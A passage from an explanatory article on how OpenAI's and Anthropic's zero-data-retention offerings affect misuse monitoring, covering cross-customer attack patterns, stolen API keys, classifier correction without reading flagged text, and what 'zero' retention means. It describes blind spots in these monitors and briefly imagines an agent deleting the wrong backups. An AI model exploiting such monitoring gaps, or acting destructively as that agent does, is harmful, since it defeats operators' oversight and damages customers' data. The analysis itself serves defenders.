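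Few criminals are likely to qualify for these arrangements. Customers need the developer's approval for ZDR, and so far both companies have designed the new systems mainly for large organisations. Anthropic, for example, consulted the security chiefs of the largest US banks through an industry group. A bank is much more likely to have a thief in its network or a careless agent than to run a hacking campaign itself. The risk will grow if the companies extend these arrangements to many small customers, whom they know less well.

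### Patterns that cross customers

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that attackers spread their work over several accounts. Neither company explains in its announcement whether its monitoring software can compare one customer's stored text with another's.

In the simplest design, the monitor would read each customer's storage separately. If accounts A, C and D belonged to three different customers, each store would contain one mildly suspicious request about Northfield, and the monitor would have no cluster to assess. It could still find an attack split among several accounts of one customer.

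To compare customers, the software would have to take some data out of each customer's store. It could send embeddings and scores to a shared index, which the online monitor by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues would need. But that would give the developer a lasting record of what the text was about, which many ZDR customers want to avoid. A bank might also refuse to have its requests judged alongside a competitor's, even if no person reads them.

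Developers keep some evidence that can link customers. OpenAI's documentation distinguishes customer content from account data and usage statistics. A ZDR agreement that covers only content would leave OpenAI with payment details and traffic volume, two of the best clues in the campaigns to copy Claude. The thousands of fraudulent accounts in those campaigns also probably would not have been approved for ZDR, so their text would have stayed in ordinary logs.

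The loss is probably greatest when credentials are stolen. The person who attacked European political parties switched among API keys stolen from several Anthropic customers. If those customers had all used Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, each might have received a report about its own key. None would have known that the same person was using the others' keys, and Anthropic might have been unable to combine the reports.

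### Correcting mistakes without reading them

A developer normally improves a classifier by studying the cases it gets wrong. For example, reviewers might read a sample of flagged text, find that the classifier mistakes a bank's reports on fraud for fraud, and add such reports to the training data. With the new systems, the developer's staff can't read the flagged text. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't use the stored conversations to train its models or its classifiers.

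Customers can choose to send examples. OpenAI, for instance, lets them share text to appeal a decision or help with an investigation. But this gives the developer a biased sample, because customers have more reason to report a false alarm than to send evidence that one of their employees broke the law. Suppose 1,000 flags include 600 false alarms, and customers send the text of 60 false alarms and 4 correct flags. About 94% of the examples the developer receives would be false alarms, compared with 60% of all flags. If the developer loosened the classifier to match these examples, it would miss more real misuse. Customers also can't send attacks that neither they nor the monitor noticed.

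A developer can work around part of this problem:

- It can train on invented examples, as Anthropic did for its weapons classifiers, and on traffic from customers without ZDR. These may not resemble a bank's internal reports or a hospital's records.
- It can compare the number of flags before and after an update. If a bank's flags triple overnight and its work hasn't changed, the update probably caused false alarms.
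- It can ask customers to mark each flag as right or wrong and send back only that answer. With enough honest answers, the developer could estimate the share of flags that are correct, but not what the wrong ones had in common.
- It can still measure recall with planted attacks, because those contain no customer's text.

The customer also has to do more work. Anthropic doesn't charge for its system, but the customer pays for storage and needs staff who can judge whether an alert matters. Large banks already monitor their employees and have told Anthropic that they want help extending this to agents. But a small law firm may get little use from an alert with no prompts or responses in it until somebody has searched the stored conversations.

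### Is it still "zero" retention?

Anthropic defines its older form of ZDR as not storing prompts or responses "at rest" (on a disk, for example) after it returns the answer. In its documentation for the new system, "not stored" means "not stored by Anthropic". The customer stores the text, and Anthropic's software can read it later.

According to The Stack, customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. With ordinary zero data retention (ZDR), a customer could delete a conversation immediately, leaving no copy for software to read later. The new system protects the conversation from the developer's staff, but it requires a stored copy, which a hacker who gets into the customer's cloud account might be able to steal.

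ZDR had exceptions before 2026 too. Anthropic could keep flagged content, and OpenAI still keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report such material. Some features also leave short-lived technical data. For example, OpenAI may hold encrypted intermediate results on its processors for up to 24 hours to answer similar requests faster.

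So the name accurately describes what the developer stores by default, but it could mislead customers into thinking that no text survives. The narrower promise is enough for many banks. Anthropic's announcement quotes Wells Fargo approving of an arrangement in which the bank keeps the logs and keys while Anthropic "operates the detection". Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at Gartner, thinks such systems could make it easier for banks and hospitals to adopt AI, but advises each organisation to check with its own lawyers.

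Gogia warns customers not to mistake OpenAI's system for a full record of an incident. In his view, zero retention shifts the work of investigating to the customer. If Northfield's agent deletes the wrong backups, OpenAI may hold only a category and a severity level, and Northfield will have to work out what happened from its own records.
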